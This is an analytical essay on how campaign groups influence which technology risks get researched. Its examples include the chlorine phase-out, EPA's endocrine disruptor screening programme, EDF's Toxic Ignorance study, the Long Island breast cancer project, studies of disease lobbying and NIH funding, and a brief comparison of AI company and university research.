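# How civil-society campaigns reshape which technology risks get studied

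## How technology risks get chosen for study

Research on technology risk examines the harm that a product, material or technique may do to people, other living things or society. It includes feeding a chemical to rats, sampling the air beside a refinery, and checking whether software treats some of its users worse than others. There are never enough scientists or money to study every risk, so someone has to choose. The resulting research agenda consists of the questions that funders pay for and those that regulators require someone to answer.

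Civil-society organisations are groups outside government and business that campaign for a public cause, such as environmental, consumer, patient and labour groups. Over the past several decades they have tried to influence which technology risks get studied by pressing for research on pesticides, neglected diseases, genetically modified crops, engineered nanoparticles and artificial intelligence, sometimes successfully. It is harder to establish how much of the research they caused, and whether more research on one harm meant less on another.

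### Who decides

Public funders, such as research councils and national health institutes, choose among proposals from scientists. Legislatures set the funders' budgets and can attach conditions. Regulators may spend little on research themselves but still cause a great deal of it by requiring makers to test their products before selling them.

Companies do most research. *Science and neoliberal globalization* (Moore, Kleinman and colleagues, 2011) reported that industry carried out 72 per cent of American research and development in 2007, universities and colleges 13 per cent, and government 11 per cent. The figures are old, and they combine product development with all other research, so they don't measure spending on the study of risk. They do indicate where the laboratories and staff are.

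*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared the papers of five AI companies with those of six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on work done before a model's release, such as testing it and training it to behave as intended, and left research on bias to the universities. Strauss and his co-authors suspect commercial motives, but a company might also leave a subject alone because academics already study it, and paper counts can't show which explanation is right. The paper makes a stronger point about access. Companies hold the logs of what users typed and the reports of what went wrong, so outsiders can test a model but can see very little of how it behaves in actual use.

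Foundations are the remaining source of money, and they can fund research on questions that companies have reasons to avoid. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported the comparison by Strauss and colleagues.

### Undone science

Campaigners looking for evidence often find that nobody has gathered it. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) defines its title phrase as areas of research that movements or civil-society organisations identify as potentially of broad social benefit, but that funders and scientists leave unfunded or incomplete, or ignore. The sociologist David Hess, a co-author who had developed the idea earlier, later narrowed the definition. In *Undone Science and Smart Cities* (Hess, 2022), which covers American campaigns against wireless electricity meters, undone science is the absence or scarcity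 of research that campaigners could have used to support their concerns.

Both definitions start from the campaigners' judgement, which is a reason for caution. A missing study might have either supported or removed their worry. Calling research "undone science" means that a group acting in the public interest wanted it and did not find it. This leaves open whether the harm is real and whether the research deserved funding more than competing projects did.

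Wehling (2012), in *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)*, listed several reasons why such research goes undone. It may cost too much or offer no prospect of profit. It may be politically unwelcome and lack powerful supporters. Or scientists may see no career in it, because it brings little reputation and few grants. Rare diseases were long neglected for such reasons, until patients' associations drew medical and political attention to them.

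A campaign may get its study and still see other experts set it aside. Frickel and colleagues, drawing on Hess, warned that the knowledge may become stigmatised and that the scientists who produced it may lose credibility and standing. They reasoned that a research field contains dominant and subordinate networks of scientists who are already competing when a study is completed, and that the study becomes part of that contest.

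Campaigners also disagree among themselves about which research is missing. At a leading British breast cancer charity, Sahra Gibbon found that most of the volunteers she interviewed raised money for the scientists' existing programme and thought it improper to tell researchers what to study. Only a marginal part of the movement was concerned with possible environmental causes of the disease. More funding also could not close every gap. In the dispute over chlorinated chemicals, critics of the industry argued that regulators could never work through so many compounds one at a time.

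Campaigns can stop research as well as start it. Joanna Kempner and her colleagues interviewed 41 researchers at prestigious American universities in 2002 and 2003 about work they considered off limits. One scientist worked only with mice and fruit flies, avoiding primates for fear of animal-rights activists. Alcoholism researchers described trials of moderate drinking as nearly taboo because Alcoholics Anonymous had succeeded in defining treatment as lifelong abstinence. Kempner's team chose the sample to find the range of such experiences, so it doesn't show how common they are. But funding records don't include proposals that scientists never write, so judging campaigns by the money they attract misses this effect.

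### How campaigners reach the people who decide

A campaign may appeal to the legislature, which can pass a law ordering an agency to study a question, or can earmark money, reserving part of a budget for a named purpose. An agency that receives an order without funds must pay for the study from its existing budget, leaving less for other work. An earmark may have the same effect if the legislature takes it from an existing budget, but need not if the money is new.

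Campaigners can also ask regulators to make companies do the testing. The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH, requires manufacturers and importers to assess the risks of their substances, a costly job that public agencies previously had to fund. How much gets studied then depends on the details of the law. Lamprou and Hess (2016), in *Finding Political Opportunities*, followed six European environmental, consumer and labour organisations that wanted REACH to deal properly with nanomaterials, materials made of extremely small particles. The law exempted quantities below one tonne, which is a large amount for such light materials. The groups also wanted a material to count as "nano" if more than 1 per cent of its particles fell in the relevant size range. They found allies in the European Parliament, which in 2009 called on the European Commission for a science-based definition. The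 Commission's 2011 definition set the threshold at 50 per cent.

The same groups also applied pressure through litigation and, less directly, bad publicity. ClientEarth, an organisation of environmental lawyers, sued the European chemicals agency over the disclosure of data. Such a suit can make public information that a regulator already holds. Several campaigners told Lamprou and Hess that industry and the Commission listened to them because both feared a repeat of the public revolt against genetically modified food. One recalled that press coverage had become more negative after a single critical report on nanotechnology in food. This is the campaigners' account of their opponents' fears. Lamprou and Hess interviewed 20 campaigners and 8 officials, but nobody from industry.

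A group may also do the research itself, or find someone to do it. Wehling noted that patients' associations pay for small projects, offer prizes and support doctoral students. In the 1970s, Dutch universities opened "Science Shops", where students supervised by senior researchers took on projects for civil-society organisations free of charge. Other European countries copied the idea in the 1980s, according to *Science Shops as key intermediary structures*.

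The best-documented example of do-it-yourself research in the work of Frickel and colleagues is a cheap air sampler known as the bucket. A Californian engineering firm designed it in 1994, and an Oakland group, Communities for a Better Environment, adapted it for people living beside refineries and chemical plants. It collects air over a few minutes, so residents can use it while a plant is burning off gas or has had an accident. Official sampling in Louisiana typically ran for twenty-four hours every sixth day. A laboratory could analyse the buckets' contents by the same federal method it used for official samples, so regulators could not dismiss the readings as an artefact of the device. They objected instead to the short sampling time. Louisiana's limits for toxic chemicals were averages over eight hours or a year, and when activists announced that benzene near one refinery had reached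 29 times the legal limit, officials replied that a sample lasting minutes could not show this. The officials were right about the wording of the standard, but the activists' real disagreement was with the standard itself. Short peaks might matter to health as much as averages do, and the official method gave activists no way to raise that possibility.

### Scientization

Many objections to a technology concern matters other than health, such as who will profit from it or lose a living, and these are often lost before they reach a regulator. Lamprou and Hess, following the sociologists Daniel Kleinman and Abby Kinchy, call this scientization. Participants in a decision come to need a high level of technical expertise, and at the same time the grounds for the decision narrow to health, safety and the environment. Scientization rests on what Kinchy, Kleinman and Autry, in *Against Free Markets,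 Against Science?*, call scientism, the belief that scientific reasoning is the best guide to policy because science stands above human values and interests.

Their main example, which Moore and colleagues also describe, is a genetically engineered growth hormone that makes cows give more milk. The chemical company Monsanto applied to sell it in the United States in 1986, when the country already had too much milk. Social scientists told Congress that the hormone would push dairying into fewer hands more quickly and hurt small producers. With such arguments, opponents won a temporary federal moratorium and two state ones. The Food and Drug Administration then rejected the economic objections, considered only a narrow range of health risks, and approved the hormone in 1993.

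In Europe, the Commission at first defended its moratoria on economic grounds, because the hormone conflicted with a farm policy meant to protect small farms. Monsanto and another manufacturer, Elanco, went to the European Court of Justice, which ruled in 1998 that such grounds were inconsistent with trade agreements. In December 1999, ministers banned the hormone permanently, relying instead on evidence that it could seriously harm cows.

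Once a regulator will consider only evidence about health, a study of farm closures has no use in the proceedings, and neither the company nor the agency has a reason to pay for one. Campaigners who want to be heard will start asking for toxicology studies. Moore and colleagues describe the dilemma this creates. A group that insists on the wider question may be excluded, while a group that recruits scientists and argues on technical grounds helps to confirm that only technical arguments count. *Democratizing Science, Debating Values*, an essay by Kinchy and Kleinman in the American magazine Dissent, favors arguing openly from values. Regulation need not be this narrow. Austria's Genetic Engineering Act of 1994 forbids licensing a product that would impose "an unbalanced burden on society", which gives officials a reason to find out whether it would.

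### Judging what a campaign did

To judge a campaign's effect, one needs to know what the campaigners asked for, what funders paid for or regulators required afterwards, and what went unstudied. One also needs to know what scientists would have studied without the campaign (the counterfactual).

In Norco, a Louisiana town where residents used the buckets, the campaign may have led to more air monitoring without getting the residents' main concern studied. They wanted to know what they were breathing at the worst moments and what it did to them. In 2002, after their samples had shown very high concentrations of toxic compounds, Shell Chemical began an extensive air monitoring programme in the town. The programme focused on long-term averages, so the effects of the short peaks went unstudied. The timing suggests that the campaign prompted the monitoring, as does a company engineer's public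 acceptance of the residents' data as legitimate. However, nobody compared Norco with a similar town that had no buckets, and Shell might have begun monitoring later for its own reasons.

Research priorities also shift without outside pressure. Frickel and colleagues mention that geneticists were becoming interested in how genes and environment interact, which might bring funding to research on the environmental causes of cancer whether or not campaigners demanded it. A campaign that arrives during such a shift will look more influential than it was.

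### Share and amount

If a funder spends 60 units of funding on one harm and 40 on another, and a campaign draws attention to the first, research on the first may grow in two different ways.

| | First harm | Second harm | Second harm's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Funder moves 20 from the second to the first | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Legislature adds 40 of new money for the first | 100 | 40 | 29% |

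A campaign about one harm can bring in new money for research on it, or lead a funder to move money from research on a second harm. The second harm's share of funding falls in both cases, but scientists working on it lose grants only when money is moved. An observer who looks only at shares will therefore conclude that the campaign displaced research on the second harm either way. Looking only at amounts will show no effect from the new money, even though the second harm now has a smaller place in the field and perhaps in the minds of the people who run it. Research on one harm can displace research on another in funding or in attention, and each kind of displacement needs separate evidence.

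Whether the second harm lost funding also depends on what the legislature would have done without the campaign. If it would have added the 40 anyway and divided it in the old proportions, the second harm would have received 16 of it and stood at 56, so its unchanged 40 is a loss. If the legislature added the 40 only because of the campaign, the second harm lost nothing. The accounts are the same in both cases, so choosing between them requires other evidence, such as committee reports or earlier budget plans.

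Funding accounts may be unreliable. A funder under pressure can relabel projects it was already paying for, a complaint critics made about American budgets for nanotechnology safety research. An agency can also redraw its categories, so that a budget line doubles in a year when no laboratory did anything new. Counts of published papers avoid these problems, but they rise as the whole field grows. If a field grows from 1,000 papers a year to 2,000 while the papers on one harm go from 50 to 80, their number rises by 60 per cent but their share falls from 5 per cent to 4.

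Such counts also depend heavily on how researchers do the counting. Strauss and colleagues found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI, or about one in eight. OpenAlex, the database they started with, had no papers from Anthropic, one of the five companies, so they collected those from the company's website. When they credited each institution only with its own authors' share of joint papers, the totals fell by about two-fifths. They counted research on systems already in use, which an earlier survey of the same field had left out, and they used a language model to sort the papers into categories. Published papers also include only what a company chooses to release, and Strauss and colleagues observed that the companies were keeping more of their findings private. If a company publishes fewer papers on a harm, its staff may have stopped studying it or stopped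 publishing what they find.

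## Chemicals, 1962 to 1998

Rachel Carson, an American biologist, published *Silent Spring* in 1962. Researchers and conservationists already suspected that pesticides and other pollutants were harming wildlife and people, and *Failure to Launch* (Maffini and Vandenberg, 2022) credits Carson's book with carrying that concern to the American public. From 1970 Congress passed a series of laws on toxic chemicals, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to apply. By the 1990s campaigners no longer had to argue for testing chemicals, and instead argued about how many to test, for which harms, at whose expense, and whether companies could keep selling a chemical in the meantime.

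### The chlorine sunset

Manufacturers use chlorine to make solvents, plastics, pesticides and many other products. DDT, the best-known insecticide in Carson's book, is a chlorinated compound, and so are PCBs, once widely used as insulating fluids in electrical equipment. Around the Great Lakes, a centre of chemical manufacturing, scientists documented threats to wildlife and people from chlorinated pollutants that last for years in the environment.

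The International Joint Commission (IJC) advises the American and Canadian governments on the waters they share. In 1990 its commissioners called for a trial of zero discharge in Lake Superior, and they later asked for a timetable to "sunset", or phase out, the use of chlorine, according to the National Wildlife Federation's *Zero Discharge & Virtual Elimination of Toxic Chemicals in the Great Lakes* (2021). Greenpeace made the same case, and both wanted governments to presume that every chlorinated chemical was dangerous unless manufacturers proved otherwise. In 1992 the commissioners called treating these chemicals as a class "prudent, sensible and indeed necessary".

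Regulators in both countries instead restricted a chemical only after a detailed calculation showed that the particular chemical posed too great a risk. Until then, the burden of proof lay with the public. Industry defended this approach. Brad Lienhart of the Chlorine Chemistry Council, a trade body, insisted that nobody could say what a product would do in the environment without examining its physical and chemical characteristics.

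Jeff Howard interviewed 27 people about the dispute, including regulators, commission staff, campaigners and chemists, for a case study in Frickel and colleagues' article. He found that each side's idea of proper research left some science undone, and he sorted the results into three pairs.

Government scientists, or companies under government orders, identify harmful chlorinated chemicals piecemeal, as suspicion falls on them. Nobody searches systematically through all of them, although people sometimes assume that the system does. Companies systematically develop chlorinated chemicals and markets for them, while developing substitutes is left to any agency or organisation that takes an interest. Howard thought developing substitutes was technically feasible, but the work had few trained scientists and little funding. One of his informants at the IJC, who did not support the sunset, granted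 that the world could live without chlorine but said it would not happen because we are "captives of our past".

The remaining two come from the campaigners' scheme, under which industry would develop the substitutes. A company that wanted to keep a chlorinated chemical would also have to show that nothing could replace it and that people could make and use it without significant harm to the environment. That work had not been done either, because a company already free to sell a chemical had no reason to make a case for it.

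Testing chlorinated chemicals one at a time could never have covered them all, even with more money. Chlorine processes yield unintended by-products, and both products and by-products break down into further compounds. Campaigners put the total in the tens of thousands, perhaps the hundreds of thousands. The IJC added that manufacturers could not precisely predict or control the mixture that came out of their plants, and toxicologists can hardly test compounds that nobody has identified. Testing combinations is harder still, since a hundred compounds can form 4,950 different pairs. Howard calls research of this kind "undoable". Under the campaigners' scheme, companies would have to defend only the few chlorinated chemicals they could not replace, so they could afford to test every one.

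Testing will stay incomplete, but that doesn't show that the untested chlorine compounds are harmful. DDT and PCBs attracted study because their damage was conspicuous, so judging the rest by them probably overstates the danger. Campaigners also relied on general toxicology, which avoids that bias, but phasing out only chlorine compounds would still have been somewhat arbitrary. Gilbertson, in a thesis on the Great Lakes, complains that the US and Canadian governments failed to keep new persistent poisons such as brominated flame retardants off the market. Bromine is chemically similar to chlorine, but a chlorine phase-out would not have covered these compounds.

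Industry resisted bitterly, neither government would act, and the IJC and Greenpeace stopped promoting the chlorine phase-out in the mid-1990s. Howard found no visible effect on policy at any level in North America, and Gilbertson thinks the recommendation reduced the IJC's credibility. A 2001 international treaty on persistent pollutants required governments to phase out twelve substances. All twelve are chlorinated, but negotiators chose each on its own well-documented record, and the treaty left out thousands of less-studied chlorinated chemicals.

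### Hormone disruption

While the chlorine campaign was failing, another group of scientists and campaigners had begun to classify chemicals by what they do in the body instead of by what they contain. One such class was endocrine disruptors, chemicals that mimic, block or otherwise interfere with hormones. Small disturbances during pregnancy or breastfeeding can have lasting effects, and tests for poisoning or tumours in adult animals may miss them.

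In 1991 the zoologist Theo Colborn and scientists from several disciplines met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, to compare their evidence that some chemicals disrupt hormones. Colborn and two co-authors presented the evidence to the public in *Our Stolen Future* (1996). The Food Quality Protection Act, enacted that August, ordered EPA to set up a programme to screen chemicals for such effects, and Congress added a similar provision to the Safe Drinking Water Act.

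The bill's history began before the book was published. Maffini and Vandenberg trace it to 1993, when Colborn and two other scientists testified to Congress about chemicals that mimic estrogen. The same year, the National Academy of Sciences reported on pesticides in children's diets. A BBC documentary, *Assault on the Male*, also helped draw public attention. Pesticide makers and agribusiness had their own reason to support the bill. It released pesticide residues from the Delaney clause, which banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals, and substituted a calculation of risk. Campaigning scientists put hormones on the agenda, but the screening order became law as part of a bill that industry supported for a different reason.

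The act required EPA to find out whether substances have an effect in people "similar to an effect produced by a naturally occurring estrogen" (quoted in EPA 2023). EPA could add other hormonal effects, make pesticide companies do the testing, and penalise those that refused. It had until August 1999 to put the programme into operation.

EPA formed a committee that included environmental, public health and worker safety groups as well as industry, government and academics. In its 1998 report, the committee noted that more than 80,000 chemicals were in use and that about 25,000 of them were unlikely to act on hormones. It wanted the programme to cover androgens and thyroid hormones as well as estrogens, wildlife as well as people, and other chemicals as well as pesticides. It also recommended testing mixtures, such as the contaminants found in breast milk. EPA accepted the broad design, including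 two tiers of tests.

The eleven Tier 1 tests, five on cells and six on live animals, show whether a chemical can interact with the estrogen, androgen or thyroid system. Tier 2 tests establish whether the interaction does harm and how the harm varies with the dose. They include a test of reproduction in medaka, a small fish, and a test of how amphibian larvae grow. A chemical can test positive in Tier 1 and turn out to be harmless. EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP) Tier 1 Assessments* states that a result showing potential to interact is not a finding that the chemical disrupts hormones.

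The law allowed only validated tests, which give consistent results in different laboratories and measure something relevant. None of the programme's tests had yet been validated. In August 1999 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and others sued EPA for missing the statutory deadline. The agency settled in 2001 and promised new dates, but Maffini and Vandenberg found that it met none of them.

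| Step | Promised in 2001 settlement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Publish first list of chemicals | December 2002 | April 2009 |
| Validate Tier 1 tests, with one exception | December 2003 | 2008 |
| Begin requiring Tier 1 tests | December 2003 | October 2009 |
| Begin requiring Tier 2 tests | December 2004 | Orders for two pesticides by early 2021 |

The first list had 67 chemicals, according to EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Timeline* (2024). Companies cancelled or discontinued 15, and EPA published results for the other 52 in 2015. It found no sign that 20 of them interact with hormones. Another 14 showed some sign, but EPA already had enough information to rule out a risk. It recommended Tier 2 tests for the remaining 18.

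Then the programme stalled. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA's Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Has Made Limited Progress in Assessing Pesticides* (2021) found that the 52 equalled about 4 per cent of the 1,315 pesticides then registered. EPA had named a second list of 109 chemicals in 2013 but never ordered tests on any of them, although Congress had told the agency to issue 25 orders a year. Even at one chemical per order, that pace would have taken 400 years to cover the roughly 10,000 chemicals that EPA considered within the programme's scope. Some staff told the inspectors that managers had instructed them to work as if the programme had no budget. In 2021 the programme had a budget of $7.5 million and about four full-time staff.

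The inspectors also objected to how EPA had handled the 18 pesticides. EPA's scientists had wanted wildlife tests on 17 of them, but managers held back the orders and had the data on those 17 reevaluated by a different method, without doing the same for the pesticides that had passed. The draft reevaluation concluded that no more wildlife tests were necessary. The inspectors warned that changing the criteria after seeing the data looked like bias, whatever the merits of the new method.

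EPA's own explanation (2025) is that it long lacked quick and affordable methods for testing thousands of chemicals, that its staff had little support from the previous administration's leadership, and that presidents repeatedly proposed eliminating the programme's budget. The first reason applies best to the years before 2009, when EPA was still validating tests, and the other two to the years after 2015.

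Campaigners kept going to court. An animal-rights group and a doctors' group sued in 2005, but the judge dismissed the case because they had shown no concrete injury, Courthouse News reported. Farmworker and environmental health groups sued in December 2022, and EPA reorganised the programme and then settled in December 2024. The Center for Food Safety, which announced the proposed agreement as a victory, said that EPA would complete assessments of 86 pesticides over ten years. EPA had said in October 2023 that it already had adequate estrogen and androgen data for the same number of pesticides, out of 403 conventional ones.

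EPA (2023) sorted the other 317 into three groups. The first had 30 that had shown activity in its computer models of the estrogen and androgen receptors, the second had 126 that nobody had run through the models, and the third had 161 that had shown no activity. By late November 2024 the agency had demanded data from the makers of 24 pesticides in the first group, though a company may respond by citing existing studies or asking for a waiver. As of 31 March 2026, EPA's *Status of Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Priority Group 2 and 3 Chemicals* recorded only one demand for data in the other two groups, sent in January to the maker of the fungicide tolclofos-methyl.

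In 2026, thirty years after the act, 52 chemicals have been through the full set of Tier 1 tests, and EPA has partial results from automated cell tests and computer models for over 1,800. The restarted programme is also narrower than the one the committee designed. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on EDSP Near Term Strategies for Implementation* (2024), written by former EPA staff, points out that the programme omits inert ingredients and drinking-water contaminants and will not routinely consider wildlife. The programme also does not cover industrial chemicals such as bisphenol A, an ingredient of plastics.

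Other scientists studied hormone-disrupting chemicals without waiting for EPA. WHO's *Evidence mounts that exposure to hormone-disrupting chemicals starts before birth* (2026) announced the first major update since 2012 of a joint assessment with the UN Environment Programme, and reports that more than a decade of research has strengthened the evidence of harm to people and wildlife. The campaign may have helped that research by making the subject prominent. But Maffini and Vandenberg trace the field's steady growth to the late 1980s, before Wingspread, so some of the research would surely have happened anyway.

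### Toxic Ignorance

In 1997 the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American campaign group with its own scientists and lawyers, asked how many common industrial chemicals had any basic safety data. For *Toxic Ignorance*, Roe, Pease and colleagues (1997) randomly sampled 100 chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts above a million pounds (about 450 tonnes) a year and that regulators had already singled out under major environmental laws. They then searched the public record for a minimum set of tests that the United States and other industrial countries had agreed on in 1990, covering poisoning by single and repeated doses, genetic damage, reproduction and fetal development.

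The record lacked the full set of tests for 71 of the 100 chemicals. Over 90 per cent had some test for acute poisoning, but 53 per cent had none for effects on reproduction and 63 per cent had none for cancer.

The choice of sample probably worked against EDF's case, because chemicals under regulation are more likely to have data than the rest of the 3,000 or so made in such volumes. The headline figure of "nearly 75%" slightly favoured its case, though. With a sample of 100, the true figure for the group sampled could lie anywhere from about 62 to 80 per cent. EDF counted only public data. It conceded that companies held unpublished tests but replied, fairly, that secret data could not reassure anybody. The study therefore measured what the public could find out, and companies may have known more.

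The National Research Council had already reported in 1984 that 78 per cent of high-volume chemicals lacked even minimal toxicity information, and Roe and colleagues saw no significant improvement in the thirteen years since. The follow-up was new in 1997. In July, EDF's director, Fred Krupp, wrote to the heads of the hundred largest chemical manufacturers, asking each to complete the basic tests by 2000. Four months later, EDF announced that eleven major companies had agreed and some had refused (Environmental Defense Fund, *Eleven Major Chemical Makers Agree to Health Tests; Some Refuse*, 1997).

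In 1998 EPA reported its own count, which found that only 7 per cent of the high-volume chemicals had a full set of basic data publicly available and 43 per cent had none. The 7 per cent was far below EDF's 29 per cent partly because EPA also looked for data on wildlife and on what happens to a chemical in the environment. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's trade body, confirmed the gap in its own study, and Vice President Al Gore asked the industry for a faster testing plan.

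The result was the High Production Volume Challenge, which the government, the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) and the association announced together later in 1998. According to EDF's *Industry to Test 2,800 Major Chemicals for Health, Environmental Effects*, companies would have 13 months to volunteer their chemicals for testing, and EPA would order tests of any left over. The industry expected to spend $500 to $700 million and finish by 2004. EDF estimated that the same work would have taken about fifty years under earlier commitments.

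This is better evidence of a campaign's influence than the other two disputes. Much the same finding had been in print since 1984 without leading to such a programme, but one followed within two years of EDF taking up the cause. Without the campaign, testing would still have happened, but slowly, since international work on high-volume chemicals had been under way since 1990.

The programme fell short of what had been announced. Companies committed to about 2,000 of the 2,800 chemicals, according to Environmental Defense (EDF's name at the time). In March 2003 the group complained that the industry needed to renew its efforts if it was to keep its promise of publishing the results by 2005. In 2005 GAO, the audit office of Congress, still found it unclear whether the programme would yield enough information for EPA's purposes.

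The minimum set of tests also determined which harms counted as basic. It contains no dedicated test for cancer, nerve damage or damage to the immune system. EDF's sample had shown that 67 per cent of the chemicals had no test for nerve damage and 86 per cent had none for immune damage. A company could complete every test in the set and do little to fill those gaps.

### Did the demand for data delay regulation?

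Some environmentalists thought that campaigns for more data helped industry. The chlorine campaigners argued that studying chemicals one at a time could not stop a long series of poisons from reaching people's bodies before anyone had documented the harm. On this view, a group that asks for more data concedes that regulators may do nothing until the data arrive, and companies can then prolong the wait by disputing each result.

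The history of these programmes gives the objection some support. Roe and colleagues themselves said that the minimum set was only a starting point, insufficient for the full risk assessment that most American laws on toxic chemicals required. An official who waited for the voluntary programme would therefore still have been waiting in 2004 for the data needed for a full assessment. EPA could also be slow to review results. GAO (1991) examined how the agency dealt with test results for 22 chemicals and recommended ways to make its reviews more timely. Maffini and Vandenberg know of no pesticide that EPA has regulated as an endocrine disruptor because of the screening programme.

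The record of the screening programme does not show that research caused delay, because it contains no chemical that EPA was ready to restrict but left alone until more data came in. From August 1999 to September 2009, before EPA had any screening results, it used its ordinary review powers to regulate 79 of 1,095 pesticides on the basis of their hormonal effects. The wait for screening did not stop those decisions, although it may have discouraged others that left no trace. A failure to order research held up the 18 pesticides that were waiting after 2015.

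EDF also replied that the law left no quicker route. GAO reported in 2005 that the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main American law on industrial chemicals, generally made EPA responsible for obtaining data, which was costly and slow. Without data, EPA had little basis for restricting a chemical, and companies that expected no restriction had little reason to produce data. Asking for data was therefore a way to start regulation. David Roe, EDF's senior attorney, claimed that the voluntary programme would also be faster than anything lawyers could have forced.

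I find the reply convincing about 1997 but less so about the years that followed.

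## Patient groups and medical research money, 1989 to 2007

Researchers have measured the effect of campaigning on research money better in American medicine than anywhere else, because the records are unusually good. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, reports its grants. Lobbyists disclose their spending, charities file tax returns, and death records give a rough measure of need. But nearly all of this evidence concerns diseases, not technologies. Patient groups usually want cures, and companies seldom lose anything when scientists look for them. How patient groups have fared may therefore be a poor guide to how a group will fare when it wants a company's product tested.

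Breast cancer patients on Long Island, in the suburbs of New York City, campaigned to find out whether pollutants had caused their disease.

### The Long Island study

Between 1988 and 1992, Long Island's two suburban counties, Nassau and Suffolk, had 139 and 133 new cases of breast cancer a year per 100,000, according to *Institutes in the Lead*. These rates were clearly higher than New York State's, which was about 122, and slightly higher than the national rate of about 130.

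Local women took their worry to Congress, which in June 1993 ordered the National Cancer Institute, part of NIH, to investigate. Brody, Tickner and Rudel (2005), in *Community-Initiated Breast Cancer and Environment Studies and the Precautionary Principle*, recount that the activists also got several features of the study's design into the law. These included a case-control study, which compares people who have a disease with similar people who do not; biological markers, or traces of exposure in the body; and a computer system for mapping pollution and cancer. The law listed suspected causes including drinking water, aircraft emissions, pesticides, electromagnetic fields and municipal waste.

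The National Cancer Institute's *Long Island Breast Cancer Study Project* reports that the whole project cost about $30.8 million up to 2007. About half of that, $15.3 million, went to studies that tested pollutants or electromagnetic fields as causes. The mapping system cost $7.6 million, a registry of families with a history of breast or ovarian cancer $4.8 million, and a project to get more women screened $2.7 million. The total overstates how much new research on pollution the campaign won, because it includes work unrelated to pollution, such as screening, and because NIH paid for some of the work by adding to grants it had already made.

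The epidemiologist Marilie Gammon led the largest study, which cost $7.9 million. Her team enrolled 1,508 women from the two counties who were diagnosed with breast cancer in the year from August 1996, and 1,556 women without it. The women answered questions about their jobs, diet, pregnancies and use of pesticides, and most gave blood.

In August 2002 the team reported no link between breast cancer and blood levels of organochlorines, the family of chlorine compounds that Greenpeace had wanted to phase out, in 646 patients and 429 controls, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Breast Cancer and the Environment on Long Island*. The result for polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, which occur in exhaust fumes, tobacco smoke and grilled food, was less clear. Gammon's team measured how far these compounds had attached themselves to the DNA of 576 patients and 427 controls. *Environmental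 toxins and breast cancer on Long Island* (2002) put the odds of breast cancer 51 per cent higher in the fifth of women with the most of this DNA damage than in the fifth with the least, with a confidence interval of 4 to 120 per cent. The odds did not rise steadily with the amount of damage, as one might expect if the damage were a cause, and women who smoked or ate more grilled food did not consistently have more of it. Gammon called the findings ambiguous.

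A separate team measured electromagnetic fields in the homes of 576 patients and 585 controls and found no link to breast cancer either. The law had also required a study of the two north-eastern counties with the highest death rates from the disease, but those counties had too few patients for a valid analysis.

### What a null result meant

The National Institutes of Health told Congress in *The Long Island Breast Cancer Study Project* (2004) that the findings "may offer reassurance to concerned individuals". Many activists had been disappointed, and News On 6's *Federal study shows no link between pollution and breast cancer* (2002) reported complaints that the study was too narrow. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute's *View Of The World Of Breast Cancer From Nassau And Suffolk Counties*, by contrast, called it "highly dubious" that the remaining studies would find a link.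 That prediction proved right, as the National Cancer Institute closed the project without finding any environmental factor that could explain the raised rates.

Brody and colleagues objected to reading Gammon's null result as an all-clear. Brody and Rudel had a stake in the question because they worked at the Silent Spring Institute, which breast cancer activists had founded, but their argument rests on the study's design. They thought the study was large and careful enough for a positive result to be persuasive, but that a null result could not rule out a link. Almost everybody carries some organochlorines, so Gammon had no unexposed women for comparison. One blood sample taken near diagnosis may show little about exposure in the womb or in youth, and blood levels shift with weight and breastfeeding.

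Later research makes it hard to believe that organochlorines in the blood of adult women explain much breast cancer. In a nested case-control study, scientists typically take blood from healthy women and wait to see who falls ill, which removes the worry about samples taken at diagnosis. *Blood organochlorine levels and breast cancer risk*, a summary by the breast cancer charity Susan G. Komen, lists pooled analyses of 9 to 14 such studies. Their estimates of relative risk lie between 0.90 and 1.00, where 1 means no difference, and none shows a significant increase. The effect of exposure in childhood is less settled.

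Activists and scientists also disagreed about which chemicals to test. The activists wanted a longer list, but the scientists chose compounds that earlier work had given them reason to suspect and that a laboratory could still detect many years after exposure. DDT lasts for decades in body fat, whereas many other chemicals leave the body within hours or a day. Gammon's team therefore spent much of its effort on pesticides that the United States had already banned, so regulators could not have used a positive result to decide what to restrict next.

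The campaign plainly caused this study, since Congress named the counties. Scientists would probably have tested the idea behind it anyway, because two small blood studies had already pointed to pesticides before the project chose its targets, and researchers elsewhere were pursuing the same lead. Activists may have had more influence on what followed. From 2003 NIH funded four centres to study how the environment affects puberty in girls, a programme that the National Breast Cancer Coalition had initiated. The Long Island blood samples could not cover that period of life.

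### Fifty-three diseases over nineteen years

Estimating how much money campaigns usually bring requires comparing many of them. *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012), by the sociologist Rachel Kahn Best, covers 53 diseases between 1989 and 2007, including various cancers, influenza and diabetes. Best compared what NIH and the Defense Department's medical research programme spent on each disease each year with the number of charities devoted to it, their spending on lobbying, the hearings at which advocates testified, and the number and characteristics of the people who died of it. The number of large disease charities rose from about 400 to more than 1,000 over the period.

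Best then found that, allowing for how many people a disease killed, each additional $1,000 spent on lobbying for it was associated with $25,000 more in federal research money the following year. Additional charities were also associated with more money.

#MEAction, a group that campaigns on myalgic encephalomyelitis (also called chronic fatigue syndrome), published an appeal for donations, *Research* (2018), in which a supporter took Best's figure to mean that the government adds $25 for every dollar given to a disease charity. But Best had measured lobbying, which is only part of what charities do, and an average across 53 diseases may not hold for any one of them. A reader of the appeal pointed out that federal money for myalgic encephalomyelitis had just fallen.

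Best also found that advocates had changed how Congress thought about medical research in general. Policymakers had once thought of research money as going to the scientists with the best proposals, for the benefit of the public. They came to see the patients with each disease as the recipients, and it then seemed natural to ask whether each group was getting its fair share and how deserving it was.

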